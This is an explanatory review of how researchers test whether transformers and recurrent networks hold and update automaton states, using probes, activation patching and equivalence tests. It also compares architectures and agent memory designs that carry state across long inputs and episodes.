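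## How to tell whether a network holds the state

Accuracy on longer strings shows how far a network's rule generalises, but networks with very different rules can be equally accurate. For example, a transformer that combines symbols in pairs and a recurrent network that updates a state could both be perfect at the trained length. To tell them apart, researchers examine or change the hidden vectors, or compare the network's answers on specially chosen strings.

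Holding the state is a weaker property than updating it. A network holds the state at a position if its hidden vectors there determine the state. It updates the state only if it also uses the state it holds to compute the next one.

### Plots and cluster scores

The t-SNE plots and silhouette scores that Lu and colleagues used can miss a state that a single entry of the hidden vector records perfectly. Looking at only one layer can also miss the state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on sequences of two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. No single layer's vectors let them read out what an ideal predictor would need to know about the past, but the vectors from all the layers together did.

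Clusters can also appear in an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers of width 64, about the size of Lu and colleagues' agent, on sequences from hidden Markov models with four states. X sorted the hidden vectors into four clusters and compared the moves between clusters with the true transition probabilities. When the symbols gave strong clues to the state, the mismatch was 0.114 for trained networks, 0.120 for untrained networks and 0.359 for random labels, where 0 is a perfect match. The untrained clusters probably reflected the current symbol, which was often enough to identify the state. Training made a clear difference only when the symbols were less informative, where the mismatch was 0.221 for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones.

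### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the state from a hidden vector $h$:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \,(w_s \cdot h + b_s)$$

Researchers leave the network unchanged, fit the probe's weights $w_s$ and $b_s$ on some strings, and measure its accuracy on others. A probe can pick out a single informative entry that a cluster score would miss.

A probe can fail even when the network has the information. If a network stores the number of 1s as a single value that rises by 0.02 with each 1, a linear probe could recover the count but not the parity, because parity alternates with every additional 1 and the probe can draw only one boundary between "even" and "odd". Probing for the count as well is therefore useful. If a probe recovers the count but not the parity, the network may be counting. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer built by hand that predicts their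 two-bit process perfectly without representing the relevant information linearly.

A successful probe can be just as misleading. X trained probes to recover the probability of each hidden state and compared three inputs: vectors from the trained network, vectors from an untrained network, and the last four symbols. Lower numbers mean a closer match to the exact probabilities:

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
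|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Probing the trained network had no reliable advantage over probing the untrained one, and a probe given only the last four symbols did at least as well as either. A successful probe on PARITY would be stronger evidence that a network holds the state, because the last four symbols of a longer random string don't help predict its parity.

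Even when a probe finds the state, the network may not use it. If a transformer is trained to output the state after every symbol, a probe near the output will find the state at every position. But the transformer may have computed each state directly from the symbols so far rather than from the previous state.

### Swapping hidden vectors

To find out whether a network uses a hidden vector, researchers can replace it with one from another string and see whether the answer changes. This is called activation patching.

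Suppose a recurrent network has read 110 and still has to read 10. The whole string, 11010, contains an odd number of 1s, so the correct verdict is "reject". We can replace the hidden vector after 110 with the one after 000 or 100. All three histories have the same length and end in 0, so the swap changes as little else as possible. If the network updates a state, the vector from 000 should leave the verdict at "reject", because 110 and 000 both contain an even number of 1s. The vector from 100 should change the verdict to "accept", because 100 contains an odd number.

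In a transformer, this swap may not change the answer, because the final position can still attend to the original first two symbols. That would be evidence that the answer does not depend on a state carried through the third position. To find out where the information is, researchers can swap the vectors at several positions together, one layer at a time.

X's swaps show why the choice of layer and output matters. When the symbols gave strong clues, swapping in a vector from a different cluster changed the prediction by 0.236, compared with 0.009 for one from the same cluster. X apparently made the swap after the last layer and measured the prediction at the same position, so the result shows that the vector affects the next prediction but can't show that the network uses it to compute later states.

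### Two mechanisms for tracking reorderings

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) combined probes and swaps to study how transformers track reorderings of three or five items. They mostly trained a version of Pythia with 160 million weights on sequences of 100 reorderings, supplying the correct result after each one.

Different methods of computing the state would give different probe results across layers. If each layer performed one update, a probe at layer $l$ would find the correct state for only the first $l$ positions. If the layers combined reorderings in pairs, it would find the correct state for the first $2^l$. At layer 5 of a network reading 100 reorderings, that is 5% of positions for step-by-step updating and 32% for combining in pairs.

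Researchers swapped vectors between pairs of sequences of reorderings that differed only in the first reordering. They ran the network on one sequence, replaced its vectors at every position up to a chosen point with those from the other, and measured how much the final answer changed. If the network combines reorderings in pairs, information about the first one moves further along the sequence with each layer, so they would have to replace a much longer stretch in deeper layers to change the answer.

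The trained networks fell into two groups. In one group, the results matched what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring reorderings in pairs, as in the tree of maps for SYM(5).

The other group of networks used an algorithm called the parity-associative algorithm. A reordering is even or odd according to the number of swaps it takes, and a whole sequence is odd if it contains an odd number of odd reorderings. These networks computed the sequence's parity in their early layers, with attention heads that focused mainly on the odd reorderings. They then worked out the rest of the answer by combining reorderings in pairs.

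In SYM(5), the symbol 0 reorders the states by four swaps and the symbol 1 by three, so the parity of the combined reordering is the parity of the number of 1s. Even and odd reorderings can both lead to any of the five states, so an agent that had learned only this parity would gain almost nothing on long strings.

Both the purely associative and the parity-associative networks were accurate up to about the training length, then deteriorated sharply. The purely associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer inputs, and their accuracy on the parity and on the full state fell at the same length. The parity-associative networks continued to get the parity right at lengths where they got the full state wrong.

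Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a network learned. Li and colleagues could also get networks to learn the parity-associative algorithm by first training them to predict parity.

Li and colleagues found no evidence that the networks updated the state step by step. The networks held the correct state at each position by the last layers, but they seem to have reached it by a shortcut. The researchers caution that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for either algorithm, and that the real mechanism is probably more complicated.

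### Neurons that respond to states

The findings differ when a transformer writes out each state before computing the next. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-like transformers to do this for three sets of 60 operations. One set is the 60 reorderings of five items that can be made with an even number of swaps.

Activation patching showed that the feedforward networks in the late layers mattered most for choosing the next state. Zhang and colleagues then looked at individual neurons in these networks. There are 3,600 combinations of previous state and next reordering, and 60 of them lead to each new state. Many neurons responded mainly to combinations that led to the same state. In the last layer, 90% of neurons matched a state under a lenient threshold, and 15.5% matched one perfectly.

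To compare two inputs, they measured the overlap between the sets of active neurons $N$ and $N'$:

$$\frac{|N \cap N'|}{|N \cup N'|}$$

The overlap was close to 1 when both inputs led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states. But Zhang and colleagues made these comparisons separately at each step, so the high overlap doesn't show that the network represents a state the same way at step 5 and step 20. They infer that different steps use partly different neurons, because only about a quarter of the neurons assigned to a state were active at any one step.

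The best evidence that these networks update a state comes from changing the written steps. Replacing older states with wrong ones hardly affected the next answer, but replacing the latest state reduced accuracy to 0.017. A network that updates the latest state should behave this way, because applying the right reordering to a wrong state always gives another wrong state.

Even so, the networks failed on longer sequences. After training on sequences of up to 20 reorderings, their accuracy was:

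| Length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer writing out states | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.868 | 0.527 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0 |
| LSTM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Failure on longer strings therefore does not prove that a network relies on a shortcut. At every step, this transformer has to find the next reordering in the input and apply it to the state. It could plausibly fail to find the reordering even if its update rule is still correct. Zhang and colleagues did find that the pattern of active neurons deteriorated beyond the longest trained step, but they doubt that this is the main cause of the failure.

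A swap that has no effect can also be misleading, because the network may have another copy of the state. When Zhang and colleagues included wrong written states in training, accuracy after replacing the latest state rose from 0.017 to 0.896. Further tests suggested that the network had learned to recover the correct state from its hidden vectors at the previous step.

### Treating equivalent histories alike

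Researchers can also check a network using only its answers, with two tests that Vafa and colleagues derived from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The compression test compares histories that lead to the same state, and the distinction test compares histories that lead to different states.

In PARITY, 11 and 00 are both even, while 10 is odd. The correct verdicts are:

| Continuation | After 11 | After 00 | After 10 |
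|---|---|---|---|
| none | accept | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject | accept |
| 01 | reject | reject | accept |
| twenty-four 1s | accept | accept | reject |

The compression test requires a network to give matching verdicts in the columns for 11 and 00, and the distinction test requires different verdicts for 11 and 10. Both tests are necessary because a network that accepts everything passes the compression test but fails the distinction test.

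The last row could show that a network uses a table of counts. The twenty-four 1s bring the total number of 1s to 26 after 11 and to 24 after 00. A network with correct answers for counts up to 25 may therefore treat the two histories differently, even though it treats them alike after every short continuation.

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to models that generate sequences. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection together with the destination. A continuation counted as accepted if the model gave every step a probability above 0.01. The training routes were either shortest paths, shortest paths with random variations in street length, or random walks:

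| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model also treated as distinguishing. By the usual measures, all three models appeared to have learned the map, but they often treated routes to the same state differently.

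The difference affected how well the models handled detours. Vafa and colleagues forced them to take random legal turns and checked whether they still reached the destination by a valid route. With a 10% chance of a detour at each step, the model trained on shortest paths succeeded 8% of the time, while the one trained on random walks always succeeded.

Looking only at the next step can hide such errors. The random-walk model scored 1.00 on compression when tested with single-step continuations, compared with 0.50 in the full test. The score also depends on the training data. On the board game Othello, a model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98.

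The compression scores can make a model look worse than it is. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and a pair failed if any continuation caused a disagreement. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of causing one, half of all pairs would fail. The shortest-path models may have low distinction scores partly because a model trained on shortest paths should give a low probability to a legal turn that is never on a shortest path.

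A perfect score would still not show how a network computes its answers. For example, a transformer that combines symbols in pairs would pass both tests at any length its layers can handle.

### Belief states in transformer activations

Other experiments suggest that transformers represent something like a state. When observations leave the hidden state uncertain, an ideal predictor keeps a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally as any summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does.

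Let the row vector $\eta$ contain the current probabilities. For each symbol $x$, the matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of producing $x$ and moving from one hidden state to another. After observing $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

One of Shai and colleagues' examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose we start without knowing where we are in the cycle and observe a 1. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the next symbol is the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If we then observe another 1, it must be the random bit, and we know that a 0 comes next. For an automaton with a known start state, there is no uncertainty, so the belief state is the automaton's state.

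Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next symbol of such processes. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-entry vectors to the beliefs reproduced this pattern. The match improved during training and held on data not used to fit the map. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern disappeared.

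In the process with two random bits, different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore kept information that was useful only for later predictions.

Later papers extend this work. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for the same structure in language models that infer a process from their input. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies whether transformers represent the parts of a process separately, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that act as well as observe.

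These findings are compatible with Lu and colleagues' plots, because the networks were trained very differently. Shai and colleagues' networks had to make a prediction at every position, and the best prediction depended on the belief, whereas Lu and colleagues' agents needed the state only at the end marker. Training those agents to predict the next symbol would not have helped, because their strings are random, so the next symbol does not depend on the parity.

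The processes also differ in how long a symbol stays relevant. In the three-state process, the hidden state keeps changing at random, so old observations gradually lose their value and recent symbols give a good estimate of the belief. In PARITY, the first symbol affects the answer as much as the last.

Shai and colleagues examined only positions within the trained context length. They also say they tested only whether the network represents its beliefs, not whether it updates them. A transformer could use the preceding symbols to compute each belief separately and produce the same fractal.

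### Combining the tests

For PARITY, idealised networks of each kind would give these results:

| Test | Lookup | Table of counts | Combining in pairs | State update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New strings of a trained length | guesses | correct | correct | correct |
| Counts of 1s beyond those in training | guesses | fails | correct if there are enough layers | correct |
| 11 and 00 with the same new continuation | agree half the time | agree while both counts are in the table | agree while there are enough layers | always agree |
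| Reversing the state held at one earlier position | no effect | no effect | depends on the position | reverses the final answer |

If training covered only a small share of the possible strings, success on new strings of a familiar length is enough to rule out pure lookup. Telling a shortcut from a state update requires both a swap and a length test, because a real update can fail on long strings and a shortcut can succeed on strings moderately longer than those in training.

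To test Lu and colleagues' PARITY agent, researchers could start by comparing its accuracy on training and new strings of length 25 and checking whether errors depend on the number of 1s. They could then probe every layer for both the count and the parity, with an untrained network as a control. Finally, they could replace the vectors at position 12 with vectors from histories that have the same length and last symbol, some with the same parity and others with the opposite parity.

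If only the opposite-parity donors reversed the verdict, and did so at many different positions, the network would be carrying a state. If neither kind of donor had an effect, researchers should swap all the vectors up to position 12 together, to check for copies of the state at earlier positions. In that test, donors with the same parity but unusually many 1s could change the verdict of a network that counts at the end, because its verdict depends on the number of 1s in the donor history, but they would not affect a network that updates a state.

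## Making a transformer carry a state forward

In an ordinary transformer, information can only move up through the layers. A later position can read what earlier positions computed in lower layers, but the top layer's result at one position can't reach the bottom layer at the next. A transformer that has computed the parity of ten symbols in its last layer therefore can't start from that parity when it reads the eleventh. Researchers have added ways to carry the result forward: the text the model writes, layers that repeat, a vector passed from token to token, and a linear recurrence that runs beside attention.

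### Writing the state into the text

When a transformer writes a word, that word becomes part of its input at the next step, so a result from the top layer re-enters at the bottom. Text that a model writes for its own later use is called a scratchpad. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on PARITY with the correct state after every symbol, so that 10110 became "1 odd 0 odd 1 even 1 odd 0 odd". At test time the network fills in the states itself. If it reads a 1 after "1 odd 0 odd", it writes "even". The two latest tokens determine each new state, and short training strings already include all four possible pairs.

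But the network can still count 1s instead of using the written states. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the scratchpad alone did not improve results on longer strings. They also had to add a recency bias, which lowers the attention scores of distant positions. With both changes, transformers trained on strings of 40 symbols made no errors on strings of up to 128, the longest tested. They also made none when the share of 1s varied between 5% and 95%, which had caused many errors in the transformer without a scratchpad.

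Training can still run in parallel, because the correct states are available in advance. At test time, the network can't write a state until it has written the previous one, so 128 symbols take 128 passes through all its layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this loses the whole speed advantage of a shortcut. The method also needs the correct state after every training symbol, which an agent rewarded only at the end of an episode does not receive.

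Interleaving also puts each symbol right beside the state it has to update. A language model more often receives the whole input first and writes its steps afterwards, so it has to find the next symbol itself. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to write out reorderings this way, and the transformers failed a few steps beyond their training length. A recency bias would probably make the next symbol harder to find, because that symbol is about as far back as the input is long.

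The network could instead search for the last few symbols it has processed, as transformers do when they copy text, but repeated groups would lead it to the wrong place. The group 10, for example, occurs twice in 10110. A random binary string of 1,000 symbols has about 500,000 pairs of positions, so a network would have to match about 25 symbols to find the right place almost every time. An agent in Lu and colleagues' language tasks would not have this problem, because its symbols arrive one at a time.

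### Repeating layers for longer inputs

A network can also go through more steps without writing anything, by using the same layers again. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation*, did this with a transformer they called RegularGPT. In its simplest form, each position first combines its symbol with the one before it. It then combines the result with the result two places back, then four places back, and so on. For the last position of 10110, the rounds are:

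| Round | Symbols covered | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 2–3 / 4–5 | odd / odd / odd |
| 2 | 1 / 2–5 | odd / even |
| 3 | 1–5 | odd |

This is the tree Liu and colleagues used to combine symbols in pairs, except that every round uses the same weights. A longer string needs more rounds (six for 40 symbols, nine for 500) but no new rule.

Chi and colleagues trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. The table gives the best and the average accuracy, in per cent:

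| Task | Ordinary transformer | RegularGPT, chunks of two | RegularGPT, chunks of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 52.3 / 50.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 88.7 |
| EVEN PAIRS | 99.7 / 73.2 | 100 / 89.3 | 100 / 96.6 |
| Moves round a cycle of five | 21.7 / 20.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 78.6 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 21.9 / 20.3 | 96.4 / 82.6 | 21.2 / 20.5 |

Larger chunks reduce the number of rounds, but the shared layer has to combine more state changes at once. Chi and colleagues think this is why the transformer failed on arithmetic with chunks of three.

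Extra rounds do not always work either. Chi and colleagues trained RegularGPT on 512-token passages of ordinary text. With chunks of 32, the model needed two rounds, which are enough for 1,024 tokens. At 2,048 tokens it needed a third round, which it had never used in training, and its predictions became far worse. With chunks of 64, two rounds cover 4,096 tokens, and the model's predictions showed no such drop up to that length.

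Jung and colleagues, in their November 2026 study of the five coloured balls, let the network learn for itself how to use the repetitions. Their repeated layer $F$ starts from zeros and receives the whole input $E$ again each time:

$$H_k = F(H_{k-1} + E), \qquad k = 1, \dots, N$$

When each swap was a short sentence of several tokens instead of a single token, the one-layer network needed position vectors to learn even the training range of 2 to 10 swaps. With them, it was perfect in that range but scored 0.3% on 11 to 19 swaps. It probably used the positions to work out which words belonged to which swap, and so learned a method that worked only at the training lengths.

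Making the repeated part larger helped much more than making an ordinary transformer larger:

| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, repeated | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Four wider layers, repeated | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Twelve wider layers, not repeated | 38.1% | 0.0% |

Even the best networks were near chance on 40 to 80 swaps. Repeating the layer more times at test time extended the range somewhat but did not prevent the failure. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that the network gradually refines its answer rather than simply carrying out one swap per repetition. Repeating a layer therefore makes it possible for a network to learn a reusable update but does not ensure that it will.

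The repetitions must also run one after another. Jung and colleagues estimate that their largest repeated network took about two hours to train on one graphics processor, twice as long as the twelve-layer transformer.

### Passing a vector from token to token

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (October 2026) adds a direct connection from the top of the network at one token to a lower layer at the next. It divides a transformer's layers into an encoder, which processes all known tokens in parallel, and a decoder, which takes them in order. For each token, the decoder adds part of its own previous output to the encoder's vector $e_t$:

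$$u_t = e_t + 0.1\, g_t \odot W r_{t-1}$$

Here $r_{t-1}$ is the decoder's previous output after rescaling, $W$ is a trained matrix, and $g_t$ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each entry gets through. Starting from $u_t$, the decoder attends to its own vectors for the last eight positions and to the encoder's vectors for all tokens so far. Its output is the prediction and also passes to the next token. For PARITY, this output would need to carry only one bit.

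The experiments compared several ways of dividing eight layers with an ordinary eight-layer transformer. In the swap task, each token either exchanges two of five items or does nothing, and the network has to give the resulting order. These are averages over three runs, using the best division for each task:

| Task | Longest training input | Test length | With feedback | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
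| PARITY | 40 | 256 | 100% | 50% |
| Swaps of five items | 32 | 256 | 97.3% | 0.85% |
| Swaps of five items | 32 | 512 | 55.7% | 0.85% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 39 | 63 | 93.4% | 33.2% |

Guessing among the 120 possible orders would score 0.83%, so the ordinary transformer had learned nothing it could use at these lengths. On swaps, the network was near chance at length 256 with one decoder layer and needed four to reach 97.3%. Without the feedback, accuracy on both PARITY and swaps was at chance from length 64 onwards, however the layers were divided.

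Feedback after every token is slow, so the researchers also tried passing the vector on only once every four tokens. PARITY accuracy at length 64 stayed at 99%, but accuracy on swaps fell from 100% to 19.6%. Within each group of four, the decoder must work out the tokens' combined effect without feedback. Four bits have 16 combinations and can only flip the parity or leave it alone, whereas four tokens in the swap task have 14,641 combinations and can produce any of the 120 reorderings.

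This explanation fits another result. When each token could be any of the 120 reorderings, the network stayed near chance even with feedback at every token. Being able to carry the state forward doesn't help much if the network can't learn how each token changes it.

Feedback slows training as well as use, because the decoder has to process the tokens of every training string in order. In a timing test, training steps ran 2.27 times as fast with feedback every four tokens as with feedback at every token, and more than four times as fast without feedback.

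### Attention beside a linear recurrence

Linear recurrent networks avoid most of this delay because their updates can combine in pairs. Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, attaches such a recurrence to a transformer. A small vector follows the rule

$$h_t = M_{x_t} h_{t-1}$$

with one matrix $M$ for each symbol. The matrices depend only on the input, never on the attention layers, so the network can compute all the vectors before attention starts. It then feeds $h_t$ into the attention layers. To count 1s modulo 5, for example, the matrix for a 1 can rotate the vector by 72 degrees.

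After training on strings of 40 symbols, this network was still about 99% accurate on modulo-5 counting at length 1,000, while an ordinary transformer scored about 20%, the same as guessing. The comparison is less informative than it looks because the ordinary transformer used a separate learned vector for each position, and the vectors beyond position 40 still had their random initial values.

Mohri traces the few errors near length 1,000 to rounding that builds up over many multiplications, and more precise arithmetic removed them. The vector must stay small because the computation needed to combine two matrices grows with the cube of its size. Mohri uses vectors with up to 32 entries, and tracking SYM(5) takes only five.

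The recurrence has to receive each symbol at the right time. Irie, Yau and Gershman (2025), in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers*, combined DeltaNet with attention over the last 16 symbols. In one version, both received every symbol at once. In two others, DeltaNet received symbols only after they had left attention's window or the current chunk, a natural way to divide recent from older material. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested at lengths of 40 to 256, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

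| Version | PARITY | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| DeltaNet after the window | 3.3 | 27.8 |
| DeltaNet after the chunk | 2.8 | 1.4 |

In the delayed versions, the recurrent state always lags the input by one or more symbols. Attention has to work out the effect of those missing symbols, which is the kind of computation the network needed DeltaNet for.

Good recall still takes a lot of computation. On three tests of finding facts in text, a transformer with 340 million weights averaged 44.7%, while DeltaNet averaged 17.4%. A hybrid with a 64-token window reached only 19.8%. Widening the window to 1,024 tokens raised the score to 40.4% but brought back much of the computation that attention requires.

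*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves that a hybrid of DeltaNet and attention can do a task that neither can do efficiently alone. The network reads a string of $n$ bits and then a position $j$, and must determine whether exactly one of two statements is true: the $j$-th bit is 1, or the string contains an odd number of 1s. For 10110 and position 3, both are true, so the answer is no.

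A hybrid model can solve this without a scratchpad, using one DeltaNet layer to compute the parity and two attention layers to fetch the bit. A model with only attention layers needs a scratchpad that grows at least as fast as some power of the input length.

DeltaNet alone needs a memory of at least $n-1$ bits. As with copying, if two strings leave the same contents in its memory, it must give the same answer for both, here at every position $j$. For those answers to be correct, the strings must agree at every position if their parities match and differ at every position if they don't. At most two strings can therefore share the same memory contents, so the memory needs at least $2^{n-1}$ possible contents. A scratchpad after the question can't recover information the memory has already lost.

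These results assume that the network stores numbers with a fixed number of digits. They concern what a network can represent, but training may not find the solution. Olmo-3-Hybrid, for instance, scored at chance on StateBench's swapping tasks.

### What each design costs in sequential steps

A processor can carry out many operations at once, but it has to wait wherever one layer needs another's result. For an input of 256 symbols, the number of layers or rounds that must run one after another is roughly:

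| Design | Sequential steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with eight layers | 8 |
| Scratchpad, with eight layers | 2,048 |
| RegularGPT, chunks of two | 8 |
| One layer repeated for each symbol | 256 |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer, four encoder and four decoder layers | 1,028 |
| The same, with feedback every four tokens | 260 |
| Rational Transductor with two attention layers | 10 |

The designs that need the fewest steps combine symbols in pairs. RegularGPT has to learn how to do this, while Mohri's network gets it from matrix algebra but can't correct small errors along the way. Some designs also do more computation per step than others, so the table doesn't predict running times.

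### Longer episodes in reinforcement learning

Few researchers have tested these designs on agents, and *Recurrent Looped Transformer* reports no reinforcement learning results. Irie and colleagues trained agents on a version of Passive Visual Match, the task of remembering a colour while collecting apples. Their hybrid had a window of 64 steps but nearly matched a transformer that could attend to all 780, and DeltaNet alone did worse. Results varied widely between the three training runs. Every episode had the same length, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hybrid would get higher returns on longer ones.

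Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the length. In their Endless T-Maze, an agent walks through a series of corridors. A signal at the start of each one shows which way to turn at its end and replaces the previous signal. Their transformer agent was GTrXL, which keeps hidden vectors from earlier steps in a cache but does not feed its top layer back to the bottom. With corridors of random length up to 10, the agents completed this share of mazes:

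| Corridors | Random turns | GTrXL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Shchendrigin and colleagues conclude that transformer agents struggle to overwrite old information. But in mazes with a single corridor, where there is nothing to overwrite, GTrXL did little better than turning at random. They suggest that its training was unstable because rewards were rare, and that could explain the other rows too. The LSTM's results are more informative because, after training on corridors of up to 5 steps, it still completed some mazes with 10-step corridors.

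*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a carried summary helps on longer episodes. Its transformer agent keeps a buffer of at most the last 32 steps and a summary of four vectors. When the buffer is full, the transformer reads the summary and the buffer, replaces the four vectors with new ones, and clears the buffer. The agent learns what to put in the summary from the reward alone.

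In one task, the agent searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. It can try repeatedly, so remembering where they are lets it open the door more often. Wang and colleagues trained agents on tasks of 500 steps and then let some continue for 4,000, without further training. The agent with the summary kept succeeding at the same rate and outperformed all the others, including a recurrent network and a transformer with access to the full history. The full-history transformer got worse as its memory grew, while the summary agent used about 1% as much memory.

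Over 4,000 steps, the agent rewrote its summary 124 times, compared with 15 times in a training task. Wang and colleagues checked that the agent used the summary. Clearing it removed its benefit, and swapping in one from another task shifted the agent's behaviour towards that task. Replacing the summary at each update was more stable than adding to it.

These tasks mostly reward an agent for remembering places, signals or totals, and none requires a long chain of updates whose order matters, as SYM(5) does. Rewriting a summary every 32 steps may be too infrequent for such a chain, since feedback every four tokens was too infrequent for swaps. Training also takes a lot of computation, because each weight update replays whole tasks and backpropagates through every rewrite of the summary. The memory needed for training therefore grows with the length of the task.
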